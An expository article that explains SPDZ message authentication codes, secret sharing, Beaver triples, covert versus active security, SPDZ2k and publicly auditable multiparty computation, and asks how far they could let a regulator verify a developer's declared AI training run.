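# SPDZ-style message authentication codes and the verification of AI training runs

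## Secret shares, authentication tags and the claim to be checked

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the holder of a secret key computes from a value. Someone without the key cannot change the value and produce a matching tag, so the key holder can detect tampering. SPDZ (named after its inventors' initials and usually pronounced "speedz") is a family of cryptographic protocols, first published in 2012, in which several parties who distrust one another compute jointly on data that none of them can read in full. The protocols use MACs to check the computation. If one party alters a number, the tags no longer match and the other parties stop.

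SPDZ belongs to the field of secure multiparty computation, in which n parties each hold a private input and want to learn the value of an agreed function of all the inputs, and nothing more (Escudero, 2022, *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation*). A Danish sugar beet auction used the technique in 2008, and a Boston study used it to compare men's and women's pay across companies that did not want to hand over their salary records.

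Training a large AI model poses a related problem. The developer runs a very long computation on private data, and everyone else has to take the developer's word for what happened. Could SPDZ-style tags replace some of that trust by letting a developer or cloud provider show an outsider that it trained a model by the declared procedure? One difficulty is that SPDZ protects the participants in a computation, and the outsider usually took no part in the training.

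*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that verification could be crucial for any agreement, because states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete claims that one country can check about another.

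### What the developer claims

Suppose a developer delivers a language model and declares how it was trained: the training data in a fixed order, the training code with its settings and random seeds, the starting values of the weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts), and the number of steps, say 100,000. A regulator wants evidence that this run produced the delivered weights. The developer is called the prover and the regulator is called the verifier.

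Training is a chain of steps. Each step takes the current weights θ, a batch d of training examples and the optimizer state s, which holds whatever the update rule needs to remember, such as running averages of earlier corrections. It returns new weights and a new state. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the step as

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ).

The function f measures the model's error on the batch, computes how that error would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient, g), and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In the simplest version, θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − η·gᵢ, where the learning rate η sets the size of the move. The output of each step is the input of the next, so a change at step 500 can affect every later step.

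The declaration combines three claims: every step followed the declared rule f, the inputs were the declared ones, and no undeclared training took place. Any one of these can be false on its own. The first is false if a developer skips half the steps and fills the record with plausible-looking weights. If the developer instead runs the declared code correctly, but on a dataset that also contains texts on writing cyber-exploits, every step follows f but the inputs are not the declared ones.

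Undeclared training is awkward to check because it takes two forms. In the first, the developer finishes the declared run and then trains the delivered model for, say, another thousand steps. The delivered weights then no longer match the end of the chain, and Liu and Sharma's stated aim is to give a verifier confidence that there were "no undeclared updates" of this sort. In the second, the developer trains a separate model on other machines and never mentions it, and even a perfect record of the declared run would contain no sign of that model.

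To rule out a second run, a verifier has to account for the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, work on the same problem for a single data centre and leave hidden data centres out of scope. Baker and colleagues treat accounting for chips and finding hidden data centres as separate tasks from checking declared work. Cryptographic tags help mainly with checking the declared run.

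Repeating whole training runs is not a practical way to check them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined. Small hardware-level differences also mean that two honest runs do not end in exactly the same weights. Reading the developer's own record is not enough either. The same paper describes a forgery that takes very little computation, in which the developer declares the finished weights to be the starting weights. A verifier therefore needs some way to establish the starting weights, the data and the steps in between.

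### Splitting a number between two people

The protocols compute with whole numbers modulo a prime p. They use only the numbers from 0 to p − 1, and replace the result of each addition or multiplication with its remainder on division by p. With p = 101, for example, the sum 77 + 66 = 143 becomes 42. Because p is prime, one can also divide by any number except 0, and the security of the tags below depends on this.

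Model weights are fractions, so they must first be converted to integers modulo p. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each number by a fixed public scale, rounds it and reduces it modulo p. With a scale of 100 and p = 101 (far too small in practice), a weight of −0.37 becomes −37, which is 64 modulo 101. The protocol therefore works on a rounded copy of the model.

Additive secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces that sum to it, here modulo 101. To share the secret 42 between Alice and Bob, a dealer picks a random number from 0 to 100 for Alice, say 77, and gives Bob 42 − 77 = −35, which is 66 modulo 101. Alice's 77 is compatible with every possible secret, because for each one there is exactly one share that Bob might hold. The same is true of Bob's share. With more than two parties, the dealer picks all but one of the pieces at random, and any group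 missing a piece learns nothing about the secret.

Alice and Bob can also compute with their shares. Suppose they hold 90 and 41 as shares of a second secret, 30. Alice adds her two shares and gets 66, and Bob adds his and gets 6. These results add up to 72, which is 42 + 30, and neither of them has learned either secret. Multiplying two secrets takes more work.

Sharing does not protect against a party who lies about his share. If Bob announces 71 instead of 66, Alice reconstructs 47 and cannot detect the error. Bob can shift the secret by any amount without knowing it. Orlandi and Scholl (2023), in *Lecture Notes for Cryptographic Computing*, show that this can break secrecy as well as correctness. In their example, the computation flips Alice's secret bit x and multiplies the result by x. The answer is always 0, so it should tell Bob nothing. But if Bob secretly flips the first factor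 back, the computation becomes x times x, which equals x, so the output reveals Alice's bit.

### A tag that a forger has to guess

The remedy is a MAC, and the simplest one fits on a line. The person who will do the checking holds a key consisting of two random numbers modulo p, α and β. The tag on a value x is

t = αx + β.

If p = 101, α = 17 and β = 58, the tag on 42 is 17 × 42 + 58 = 772, which is 65 modulo 101. Bob holds the value 42 and the tag 65, and Alice holds the key. When Bob later presents a value and a tag, Alice recomputes the tag from that value and compares it with the one Bob presented.

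If Bob submits a different value x′ with some tag t′, Alice accepts only if t′ = αx′ + β. Subtracting the equation for the true pair gives t′ − t = α(x′ − x). Since x′ differs from x, his forgery works for exactly one value of α, namely (t′ − t)/(x′ − x). Bob can't learn anything about α from the one valid tag he has seen, because for every α there is one β that would have produced it. All p possible values of α therefore remain equally likely, and he succeeds with probability 1/p.

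The bound does not depend on how fast Bob's computers are, because he can do no better than guess. Cryptographers call such a MAC information-theoretic. With p = 101, a forgery succeeds about one time in a hundred, which is far too often for the MAC to be useful. Orlandi and Scholl put the minimum for p at 40 to 60 bits. At 60 bits, the chance is roughly one in a billion billion.

Alice can safely use the same α and β for only one value. If she uses them for two, Bob can subtract the tags, solve for α and forge a tag on any value. She can prevent this by keeping α fixed and drawing a fresh β for each value. The 1/p bound still holds, and the sum of two tags, t₁ + t₂ = α(x₁ + x₂) + (β₁ + β₂), is a valid tag on x₁ + x₂ under α and β₁ + β₂. The parties can therefore add shared values and their tags without anyone issuing new tags. SPDZ also splits α among the parties, so that nobody holds it.

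The tag has two limits that matter for training. It is evidence only to someone who knows that the prover did not have the key, since anyone with the key can tag any number. It also shows only that a value has not changed since somebody tagged it. In Orlandi and Scholl's protocol, a trusted dealer hands out the original tags. If a developer starts with the wrong dataset, every tag on that dataset will still be valid.

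### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data. It is usually made with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string and makes it infeasible to find two files with the same string. A good commitment is binding, meaning the developer cannot later open it to different data, and hiding, meaning the published string does not reveal the data. A hash alone does not hide data that are easy to guess, because an observer can hash the guesses and compare. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for checking the output of commercial language models, therefore mixes 256 fresh random bits into each entry and again into the final string. Without them, an empty response would always produce the same recognisable string. Anyone can check an opened commitment without a key, whereas checking a MAC requires one. However,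 the binding property is only computational, so it would fail against an opponent with unlimited computing power. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing training, lists binding commitments as the first of its trust assumptions, and its verifiers choose what to inspect only after the provider has posted the commitments. A binding commitment prevents a developer from changing the dataset later, but it does not show whether the dataset was false when the developer committed to it.

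A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else about the hidden data. Escudero gives the example of a bank customer who proves that a balance exceeds some threshold without disclosing the balance. Liang and colleagues credit the idea to Goldwasser and co-authors in 1989 and list three requirements. An honest prover with a true statement can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts (completeness). A cheating prover with a false statement succeeds only with negligible probability (soundness). The verifier learns only that the statement is true (zero knowledge). Such proofs can also be applied to training. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a developer using the ZkAudit system commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can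 later ask for further facts about the committed dataset and weights.

A paper's title can suggest a different claim from the one its system proves. Liang and colleagues have "proof of training" in their title, but their prover shows that a committed model reaches a certain score on texts the auditor chose after the commitment. The proof does not cover gradients or the optimizer, which is a large part of why the method needs little computation. The authors are open about this limit. A model trained on forbidden data could still pass if its score was good enough.

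### How badly the other side might behave

Every guarantee in this field assumes a particular type of adversary. A passive, or semi-honest, adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees. An active, or malicious, adversary may do anything. The assumption can differ between the two sides of an audit. Liang and colleagues assume a malicious trainer and a semi-honest auditor, who reports the result correctly but may try to learn the weights. Assuming a passive trainer would defeat the purpose of the audit, since a developer who always follows the declared procedure needs no checking.

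Protocols that protect against active adversaries have often been inefficient, and in 2007 Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* proposed a model between passive and active security. A covert adversary may deviate in any way it likes but wants to avoid being caught. The paper had in mind companies, politicians and diplomats, who cannot be assumed honest but would find exposure too embarrassing to risk. A protocol has deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. This probability applies to each attempt, so someone who cheats on one occasion in a hundred will be caught on at most one of them. The definition also forbids false accusations, except with negligible probability.

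Their protocol shows where such a number comes from. One party has to prepare a scrambled version of the computation for the other and might prepare a wrong one. So it prepares two, and the other party picks one at random to inspect. This catches a single bad copy half the time, so ε = 1/2. With ten copies, all but one of them inspected, ε rises to 9/10. Audits that re-run randomly chosen pieces of a training run get their detection probabilities in much the same way.

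The deterrence factor does not guarantee that cheating fails. Aumann and Lindell state explicitly that a cheater who escapes detection may learn all the other parties' inputs and dictate their outputs. In one of their three versions of the definition, even a cheater who is caught may learn the inputs, while in the strictest version a caught cheater learns nothing. With the MAC, by contrast, an attempt to forge a tagged value fails with probability 1 − 1/p, which is in practice an ε of 1, but only for forgery of tagged values.

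Whether ε = 9/10 is good enough depends on the stakes. If the developer gains G from undetected cheating and loses L if exposed, it benefits on average from cheating when (1 − ε)G exceeds εL. At ε = 9/10, that means G is more than nine times L. Choi and colleagues model the dishonest trainer as a covert adversary, one who lies about the data only if the lie will very probably go unnoticed. That assumption seems reasonable for a company with a reputation and a regulator, but less obviously right for a government that would accept being exposed once it had the model.

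## How SPDZ detects a changed value

In the example with one key holder, Alice did the checking and only Bob could cheat. In a joint computation, each party holds a piece of every secret number and might lie about it, so each party needs a way to check the others.

One solution is to repeat the two-person arrangement for every pair of parties, as in BDOZ, a 2011 protocol named after Bendlin, Damgård, Orlandi and Zakarias. For every share that party i holds, each other party j has a private key, and party i has the matching tag. When party i announces the share, it also sends the tag, and party j checks it immediately. With ten parties, each secret number has ten shares and each share needs nine tags, for a total of 90. Doubling the number of parties roughly quadruples the number of tags.

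*Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) proposed SPDZ, which tags the secret number itself under a single global key α and splits both the tag and the key among the parties. Ten parties now hold ten shares of the number and ten shares of its tag. In the conference talk on the paper, Damgård and colleagues said that multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes 0.05 milliseconds in SPDZ and 7.7 milliseconds in BDOZ, excluding the preparation that both protocols need.

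Using a single key creates a problem that BDOZ does not have. The parties need α to check a tag, but anyone who learns α can forge any tag in the computation. Most of the protocol's design addresses this problem.

### What each party holds

For a secret number x, party i holds a share xᵢ of the number and a share mᵢ of the tag αx. It also holds a share αᵢ of the key, which stays the same throughout. Here is an example with p = 101 and two parties, Alice (party 1) and Bob (party 2):

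| | Key share | Value share | Tag share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Bob | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| Sum modulo 101 | α = 17 | x = 30 | αx = 5 |

The tag is 17 × 30 = 510, which is 5 modulo 101. Alice and Bob each see only the numbers in their own row, which are compatible with every possible key and every possible secret.

SPDZ can leave out the β of the simple tag αx + β because nobody holds the whole tag. Bob has only a share of it, which looks random to him.

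Addition works as before, except that each party also adds its tag shares. To multiply a secret by a public number c, each party multiplies both of its shares by c. To add a public number, only one party adds it to its value share. If Alice and Bob want to add 10 to their secret, Alice raises her value share from 12 to 22. Each of them then adds 10 times their own key share to their tag share, so Alice gets 2 + 50 = 52 and Bob gets 3 + 120 = 123, which is 22 modulo 101. The tag shares now sum to 74, which equals 17 × 40 modulo 101. None of these operations requires the parties to send messages.

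The parties enter their private inputs by the same rule. Suppose Alice wants to enter 30. Before the inputs are known, the preprocessing phase gives the parties shares of a tagged random number r that only Alice knows. She announces 30 − r, which reveals nothing about her input, and the parties add this public number to their shares of r to get shares of 30.

Because the tags go through the same operations as the numbers, they also protect the arithmetic. Suppose Bob should add his shares of x and y but instead subtracts his share of y from his share of x, in both the value shares and the tag shares. The shared value is then wrong by −2y₂, where y₂ is his value share of y. The tag would match this value only if it were wrong by −2αy₂, but it is wrong by minus twice his tag share of y, which is an unrelated random number. The mismatch stays in the data until the parties check the tags.

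If the learning rate is public, the simplest training update therefore needs no communication, except for the rounding that fixed-point numbers require after a multiplication. Computing the gradient g is harder because it requires multiplying secret weights by secret data.

### Multiplying two secrets

If Alice and Bob each multiply their share of x by their share of y, they get x₁y₁ and x₂y₂, but the product xy also contains x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, which neither of them can compute alone. SPDZ solves this with a technique that Donald Beaver published in 1991. During preprocessing, the parties create shares of a Beaver triple, which is three tagged numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random, c = ab, and nobody knows any of the three.

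To multiply x by y, the parties open two differences, which means that they announce their shares and add them up:

u = x − a and v = y − b.

Since x = a + u and y = b + v, the product is

xy = (a + u)(b + v) = c + ub + va + uv.

The parties now know u and v, and they hold shares of a, b and c. The right-hand side contains only additions and multiplications by public numbers, so each party can compute its shares of xy and the matching tag on its own.

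For example, let x = 30, y = 42, a = 77 and b = 9, so c = 693, which is 87 modulo 101. The parties open u = 30 − 77, which is 54 modulo 101, and v = 42 − 9 = 33. The formula gives 87 + 54 × 9 + 33 × 77 + 54 × 33 = 4,896, which is 48 modulo 101. Multiplying directly gives 30 × 42 = 1,260, which is also 48 modulo 101.

Opening u reveals nothing about x as long as a is random and the parties use it only once. If they used the same a for another secret x′, anyone could subtract the two opened numbers and learn x − x′. Each multiplication therefore uses up a triple, and a long computation needs a very large number of them.

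### Where the triples come from

The 2012 protocol makes its triples with somewhat homomorphic encryption, which lets the parties add encrypted numbers, and multiply them a limited number of times, without decrypting them. SPDZ never needs more than one multiplication in a row. Each party picks random numbers aᵢ and bᵢ and broadcasts encryptions of them, with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the contents and that they are not too large. The parties add the ciphertexts to get encryptions of the sums a and b, then multiply those to get an encryption of ab.

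The parties still have to turn the encrypted product ab into shares. Each party adds an encrypted random mask fᵢ, and together they decrypt ab + f, where f is the sum of the masks. One party's share is this total minus its own mask, and every other party's share is the negative of its mask, so the shares sum to ab. The parties make the tags the same way, by multiplying an encrypted number by an encryption of α and splitting the result into shares.

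The joint decryption is secure only against parties who follow the protocol. A cheater can add an error Δ of its choice to the result, so that c = ab + Δ. Damgård and colleagues accept this weakness because it makes decryption cheaper, and they catch the error afterwards by sacrificing a second triple (f, g, h), where f is now simply the first number of that triple. The parties draw a public random number t, open ta − f and b − g, and use these two values to compute

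t(c − ab) − (h − fg).

If both triples are correct, the result is 0. If c is off by Δ and h is off by Δ′, the result is tΔ − Δ′, which is 0 for only one value of t. The cheater must choose the errors before anyone knows t, so a bad triple passes with probability 1/p. The parties discard the second triple because the opened numbers would link it to the one they will use.

On three machines in a local network, preparing one 64-bit multiplication took about 13 milliseconds, roughly 260 times as long as carrying it out. This is why later work on SPDZ has concentrated on preprocessing.

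### The check

The parties open two numbers for every multiplication, and anyone can lie about a share at that moment. During the computation they do not test these numbers at all. Everyone sends a share to one party, who announces the sum, and the rest carry on as if it were correct. (That party could also announce different sums to different people, so the parties compare short hashes of what they received.)

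In the 2012 version, the parties check the tags once, just before they reveal the output. They commit to combinations of their tag shares and then open the key α. By then, a cheater who learns the key can no longer change anything. But opening the key makes all the remaining preprocessed data useless, so the parties have to repeat the preprocessing for their next computation. A 2013 revision avoided this with a check that never opens α, and later protocols have kept that check. *SPDZ2k* (Cramer, Damgård and colleagues, 2018) describes SPDZ in this form.

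Let z₁, …, z_T be all the numbers the parties have opened so far. The check has four steps:

1. The parties jointly draw random coefficients r₁, …, r_T.
2. Everyone computes the same public number x = r₁z₁ + … + r_T z_T, and each party combines its tag shares with the same coefficients to get mᵢ.
3. Party i computes σᵢ = mᵢ − αᵢ·x and commits to it.
4. When all the commitments are in, the parties open them and test whether the σᵢ sum to 0.

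If everyone has been honest, the mᵢ sum to αx and the αᵢ sum to α, so the σᵢ sum to αx − αx = 0. Each σᵢ contains a random tag share, so opening the σᵢ does not reveal anyone's key share.

The parties must commit to their σ values before revealing them. Otherwise, a cheater could wait for the other σ values and then announce whatever number brings the total to 0. The parties must also generate the random coefficients after opening the numbers. If they simply added up the opened numbers, Bob could raise one by 1 and lower another by 1, and the errors would cancel. With random coefficients, the combined error is r₁ − r₂, and Bob can't make that 0 because he doesn't know r₁ or r₂ when he changes the numbers.

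This example uses the numbers from the table, with a single opened value and a coefficient of 1. If Bob honestly announces 18, the opened value is 30. Alice computes 2 − 5 × 30 = −148, which is 54 modulo 101, and Bob computes 3 − 12 × 30 = −357, which is 47. The sum is 101, which is 0 modulo 101, so the check passes.

Now suppose Bob announces 19, so that the opened value is 31. Alice's σ is 2 − 5 × 31 = −153, which is 49 modulo 101. Bob's is 3 − 12 × 31 = −369, which is 35. These sum to 84, which is equivalent to −17, so the check fails.

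Bob could have made the check pass by committing to 52 instead of 35, that is, by adding 17. In general, if a cheater changes the opened value by e, the sum becomes −αe, and the cheater must add αe to cancel it. Cascudo and Gundersen, in *A Secret-Sharing Based MPC Protocol for Boolean Circuits with Good Amortized Complexity*, point out that guessing αe amounts to guessing α, because the cheater knows e and can divide by it. Bob knows only that α is 12 plus Alice's share, which could be any of 101 numbers, so his chance of guessing α is 1 in 101.

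The failed check reveals the key. Bob knows his error was 1 and sees a total of −17, so he can conclude that α = 17. This is harmless if the parties stop at once and never use that key again, which is one reason SPDZ aborts instead of correcting the error and continuing.

The timing of the check also protects privacy. Every number the parties open before the check has a random mask, and the output stays in shares until the check has passed. In Orlandi and Scholl's example of the flipped bit, the parties would abort before Bob could read an output. The output has its own tag, which the parties check when they open it.

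### The exact odds

When one check covers many values, a cheater can succeed in two ways. The errors may cancel under the coefficients the parties draw, which has probability 1/p if the coefficients are independent. Otherwise, the cheater has to guess α, which succeeds with probability 1/p. Damgård and colleagues therefore bound the total probability at 2/p, however many values the parties opened.

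Drawing a separate random coefficient for every value would take a lot of work, so the parties in the 2012 protocol draw one random number r and use its powers r, r², …, r^T. The combined error is then a polynomial in r of degree at most T, which is 0 for at most T values of r. This raises the bound to (T + 1)/p. Because the parties stop as soon as any check fails, the chance that the whole computation ends with a wrong output is also at most (T + 1)/p. Alternatively, the paper suggests that the parties expand a short random seed into T coefficients. The bound is then close to 2/p again, provided that nobody can break the generator that expands the seed.

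The difference between these bounds can matter at the scale of AI training. With a 64-bit p and a trillion opened values, (T + 1)/p is about 1 in 18 million. With 10²⁵ opened values, roughly the number of arithmetic operations in a very large training run, the bound would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. A 128-bit p would reduce it to about 3 in 100 trillion. The revised protocol also allows checking in smaller batches during the computation.

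The check is weak in very small fields. If the parties compute on single bits, p is 2 and a cheater guesses the key correctly half the time. One remedy is to embed every bit in a field with 2ˢ elements, but Cascudo and Gundersen note that this multiplies communication by s. Their protocol shares the data as strings of bits and puts only the tags in the large field. It runs many copies of the same computation in parallel, and each party sends around 10 bits per multiplication in each copy.

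### Which part of SPDZ is covert

The tag check during the computation is secure against active cheating, and with a large p it misses a changed value only with the tiny probabilities just given. Some variants relax the work done before the computation and have only covert security, meaning that they catch a cheater with some moderate probability. People sometimes mix up these two phases and describe SPDZ itself as covertly secure.

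That work has two parts. The parties need an encryption key pair with the secret key split into shares among them, which the 2012 paper assumed they already had. They also need proofs that every party encrypted suitable numbers, and these proofs take a lot of computation. Damgard, Keller and colleagues ran SPDZ on a standard encryption benchmark in *Implementing AES via an Actively/Covertly Secure Dishonest-Majority MPC Protocol* (2012) and reported large speed gains from settling for covert security. The 2013 revision of SPDZ added a covertly secure way to generate the encryption keys and offered both covert and active versions of preprocessing.

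The tag check assumes that nobody knows α and that the triples are random and secret. A party who cheats in a covert preprocessing phase and escapes detection may have broken those assumptions, and passing the check is then little evidence that no value was changed. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) adds that in the ordinary covert model, a party who catches a cheater cannot prove the cheating to anybody else.

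Speed was the reason for accepting all this. MASCOT, a later protocol that Keller, Orsini and Scholl published in 2016, largely removed that reason by replacing the homomorphic encryption with oblivious transfer. In an oblivious transfer, a sender offers two messages and a receiver gets one of them. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other.

This is enough to multiply two private numbers. Suppose Alice holds a single bit and Bob holds a number b. Bob picks a random r and offers the messages r and r + b. Alice takes r if her bit is 0 and r + b if it is 1. She then holds r plus her bit times b, and Bob keeps −r, so they have shares of the product. If Alice holds a longer number, they repeat this for each of its bits, multiply each result by the bit's place value, and add up the results. They can get shares of the missing terms x₁y₂ and x₂y₁ of a multiplication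 in the same way. MASCOT adds steps that catch parties who use inconsistent inputs, and it ends with a sacrifice check much like the one in SPDZ.

The MASCOT paper compared the methods for two parties and 128-bit numbers:

| Preprocessing | Multiplications prepared per second |
|---|---|
| SPDZ, active security | 23.5 |
| SPDZ, covert security with detection probability 1/10 | 204 |
| MASCOT, active security | 4,842 |

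Covert security made SPDZ about nine times faster, but MASCOT was more than 20 times faster still, without giving up any security. These figures show how much the choice of method matters, but they are ten years old and don't reflect today's speeds.

They also give a rough idea of the work in training. Processing one training example in a simple network with a million weights takes about three million multiplications, one million to compute the model's answer and two million for the gradient. If every multiplication uses its own triple, the active version of SPDZ would have needed around 35 hours to prepare for that one example, and MASCOT about ten minutes.

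### Tags for ordinary computer arithmetic

SPDZ computes modulo a prime, whereas ordinary processors work with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers and drop whatever overflows, which means they compute modulo 2ᵏ. A protocol that also computed modulo 2ᵏ could run existing integer code with fewer changes. But SPDZ's tags do not work modulo 2ᵏ, because their security depends on being able to divide by any error e, and division by even numbers is impossible modulo 2ᵏ.

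A cheater can exploit this easily. Suppose k = 8, so all arithmetic is modulo 256, and Bob adds 128 to an opened value. The tag should then change by 128α. If α is even, 128α is a multiple of 256, which counts as 0, so Bob doesn't need to change the tag. Half of all keys are even, so he escapes detection half the time. Using longer numbers doesn't change these odds, because the error 2ᵏ⁻¹ works equally well for every k.

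Cramer and colleagues solve the problem by adding s extra bits. The parties compute modulo 2ᵏ⁺ˢ, with a random key of s bits, but only the lowest k bits of each number count as the result. To change the result, a cheater has to change at least one of those k bits. The error may still be even, but it can contain at most k − 1 factors of 2. Dividing those out leaves an odd number, which has an inverse, so the cheater still needs to know all s bits of the key. The chance of passing is at most 2⁻ˢ.

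With k = 8, Bob's error of 128 now has to match a tag modulo 2⁸⁺ˢ. The product 128α is 0 modulo 2⁸⁺ˢ only if α is a multiple of 2ˢ⁺¹, and the only such s-bit key is 0.

Checking many values at once needs a more careful analysis, because a random combination of errors can pick up extra factors of 2. A simple argument bounds the chance of missing an error at only 2⁻ˢᐟ². Cramer and colleagues use a finer argument to lower the bound to (1 + s/2) · 2⁻ˢ, which is roughly 2⁻⁵⁹ for s = 64. Because of the extra bits, preparing the triples takes about twice as much communication as in MASCOT, although Cramer and colleagues describe the overall efficiency as comparable to that of SPDZ.

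Arithmetic modulo 2ᵏ suits models whose weights are whole numbers or fixed-point numbers. Most training uses floating-point numbers, which different chips round in different ways after each operation. Neither SPDZ nor SPDZ2k reproduces this rounding unless the parties write it into the computation, which adds considerable computation. A developer would have to run the training itself inside the protocol, because SPDZ tags cannot be added afterwards to a normal GPU training run.

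### When the guarantee holds

Damgård and colleagues prove that SPDZ is secure even if all the parties except one collude to cheat. The honest party is essential because its key share keeps α secret and its check stops the computation if a tag is wrong. If all the parties collude, they can add up their key shares and produce a valid tag for any number they like. A developer who runs every party on its own servers can do the same, so a passed check gives outsiders no evidence that the values are unchanged.

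One honest party cannot force the others to finish, and a cheater can make the computation abort at any time. In the basic protocol, the parties then learn that something went wrong but not who caused it. This would be a serious practical weakness in a training run that lasts for months, because one unreliable participant could stop the run repeatedly.

The key also has to stay hidden for as long as the parties use it. During preprocessing, every party broadcasts its share of α in encrypted form, so anyone who later broke the encryption, or collected all the shares of the decryption key, could read α from the recorded messages. No amount of computing power helps a cheater guess a key it has not seen, but SPDZ as a whole is secure only against adversaries who cannot break the encryption. The proof for the preprocessing phase also assumes that the adversary decides at the start which parties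 to corrupt, so it does not cover an adversary who watches the protocol run and then bribes someone.

Finally, the parties must agree on the computation before they carry it out. For training, they must fix the model's architecture, the update rule, the batch size and the order of the data. With the 2013 revision, they can agree in stages. They might run a thousand steps, check the tags, open the model's current error and then decide together whether to continue, all under the same key. But the tags protect the agreed computation even if it contains a mistake or a harmful instruction that the honest party missed.

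## Letting an outsider check a joint computation

An honest participant in SPDZ can trust a passed check because it knows that nobody else has seen its share of the key. An outsider does not know this about any participant's share. Suppose Alice and Bob, from the earlier example, collude. They add their key shares, 5 and 12, to get α = 17. The true output is 30, but they want to report 40, whose matching tag is 17 × 40 = 680, or 74 modulo 101. Bob changes his value share from 18 to 28 and his tag share from 3 to 72, so the value shares now sum to 40 and the tag shares to 74.

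Alice computes 2 − 5 × 40 = −198, which is 4 modulo 101. Bob computes 72 − 12 × 40 = −408, which is 97 modulo 101. The two results add up to 101, which is 0 modulo 101, so the check passes. An outsider who reads the record of the check sees both results but neither key share, so any other pair of numbers that adds up to 0 modulo 101 would look just as valid to them.

A developer who splits a training run among ten of its own servers is in the same position, even if the servers are in different buildings and follow SPDZ exactly. Renting all ten from a cloud provider doesn't help if the provider is making the claim itself or is willing to collude with the developer. A regulator can rely on the tags only if it has good reason to believe that at least one server belongs to somebody who would not collude. The regulator could run that server itself, but it would then be taking part in the training.

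### Commitments on a public board

In an election or auction, many voters or bidders may send their inputs to a few servers and want to check the result without trusting any of them. *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) extends SPDZ so that anyone with the record of the protocol can check the output, even if every server is corrupt.

Their extension attaches a public commitment to every secret number. Zyskind, Nathan and Pentland (2015), in *Enigma*, a design for private computation on top of a blockchain, set out the parts. For a secret s, the servers hold tagged shares of s as before, and also tagged shares of a random companion number r. Everyone can see the value

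C = gˢhʳ,

which is called a Pedersen commitment. Here g and h are two fixed public numbers whose exponents behave like numbers modulo p.

A toy version works modulo 607, with g = 64 and h = 122. Both give 1 when raised to the power 101, so their exponents count modulo 101. The commitment to 30 with companion 5 is 64³⁰ × 122⁵, which is 348 modulo 607. The commitment to 42 with companion 8 is 36. Multiplying the two commitments gives 348 × 36 = 12,528, which is 388 modulo 607. This equals 64⁷² × 122¹³ modulo 607, the commitment to 30 + 42 = 72 with companion 5 + 8 = 13. So somebody who sees only 348 and 36 can work out the commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers without learning either of them. Cryptographers call such a commitment homomorphic.

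The servers post the commitments, and every number they open, on a public bulletin board, which anyone can read and add to but nobody can alter. The board must show the same content to every reader. Zyskind and colleagues use a blockchain as the board and accept that their system is only as secure as that blockchain. A developer under audit could not host the board on its own website, because it could replace old entries or show the regulator a different version.

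The auditor follows the computation from start to finish using only the board:

1. For each input x, the board holds a commitment to a random mask m from the preprocessing phase and the public number x − m. The auditor multiplies the commitment by g raised to the power x − m and gets a commitment to x.
2. Where the servers added two secrets, the auditor multiplies their commitments. Where the servers multiplied a secret by a public number, the auditor raises the commitment to that power.
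3. Where the servers multiplied two secrets x and y with a triple (a, b, c), they opened u = x − a and v = y − b together with the companions. The auditor tests both openings against the commitments and then computes C_c · C_bᵘ · C_aᵛ · gᵘᵛ, which is a commitment to xy.
4. At the end, the servers publish the output z and its companion r. The auditor accepts if gᶻhʳ equals the commitment from the previous steps.

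Step 3 is Beaver's formula again, this time in the exponents.

No step of the audit uses the key α or any other secret, so it does not matter who knows α. If all the servers agree to report 40 instead of 30, they can still make a valid tag, but the auditor does not check tags. The commitment 348 is already on the board, so to pass the audit the servers need a companion r for which 64⁴⁰ × 122ʳ is also 348.

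The audit also depends on the triples. If the servers commit to a triple in which c is not ab, every later step will pass the audit and the product will still be wrong. SPDZ catches bad triples by sacrificing a second triple with a public random number t, but if all the servers collude, they can choose t themselves. If the two triples have errors Δ and Δ′, setting t = Δ′/Δ makes the test give 0. An auditor therefore needs zero-knowledge proofs for the preprocessed values. Ordinarily the verifier picks a random challenge for such a proof, but here the servers have to derive it by hashing what they have already posted, so they can't choose it freely and anyone can recompute it later. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen, 2023), a survey of 37 schemes, places the 2014 protocol in a group that uses such proofs.

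### What the audit assumes

In the toy example the servers can cheat by trying companions one after another until they find that 23 works, since 64⁴⁰ × 122²³ is 348 modulo 607. Such a companion exists for every possible output, so the commitment reveals nothing about the hidden number, even to someone with unlimited computing power. But this also means the commitment binds the servers only as long as they cannot find the other companions.

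Anyone who knows how g and h are related can compute the false companion directly. In the toy example g = h⁷⁹, so the servers can compute it as 5 + 79 × (30 − 40) = −785, which is 23 modulo 101. Finding the exponent 79 from g and h is the discrete logarithm problem. It is easy with 101 possibilities, but the groups that cryptographers use have around 2²⁵² elements, and the best known methods for an ordinary computer would take roughly 2¹²⁶ steps. Whoever sets up the system must also generate g and h so that nobody knows the relation, for instance by hashing a public text.

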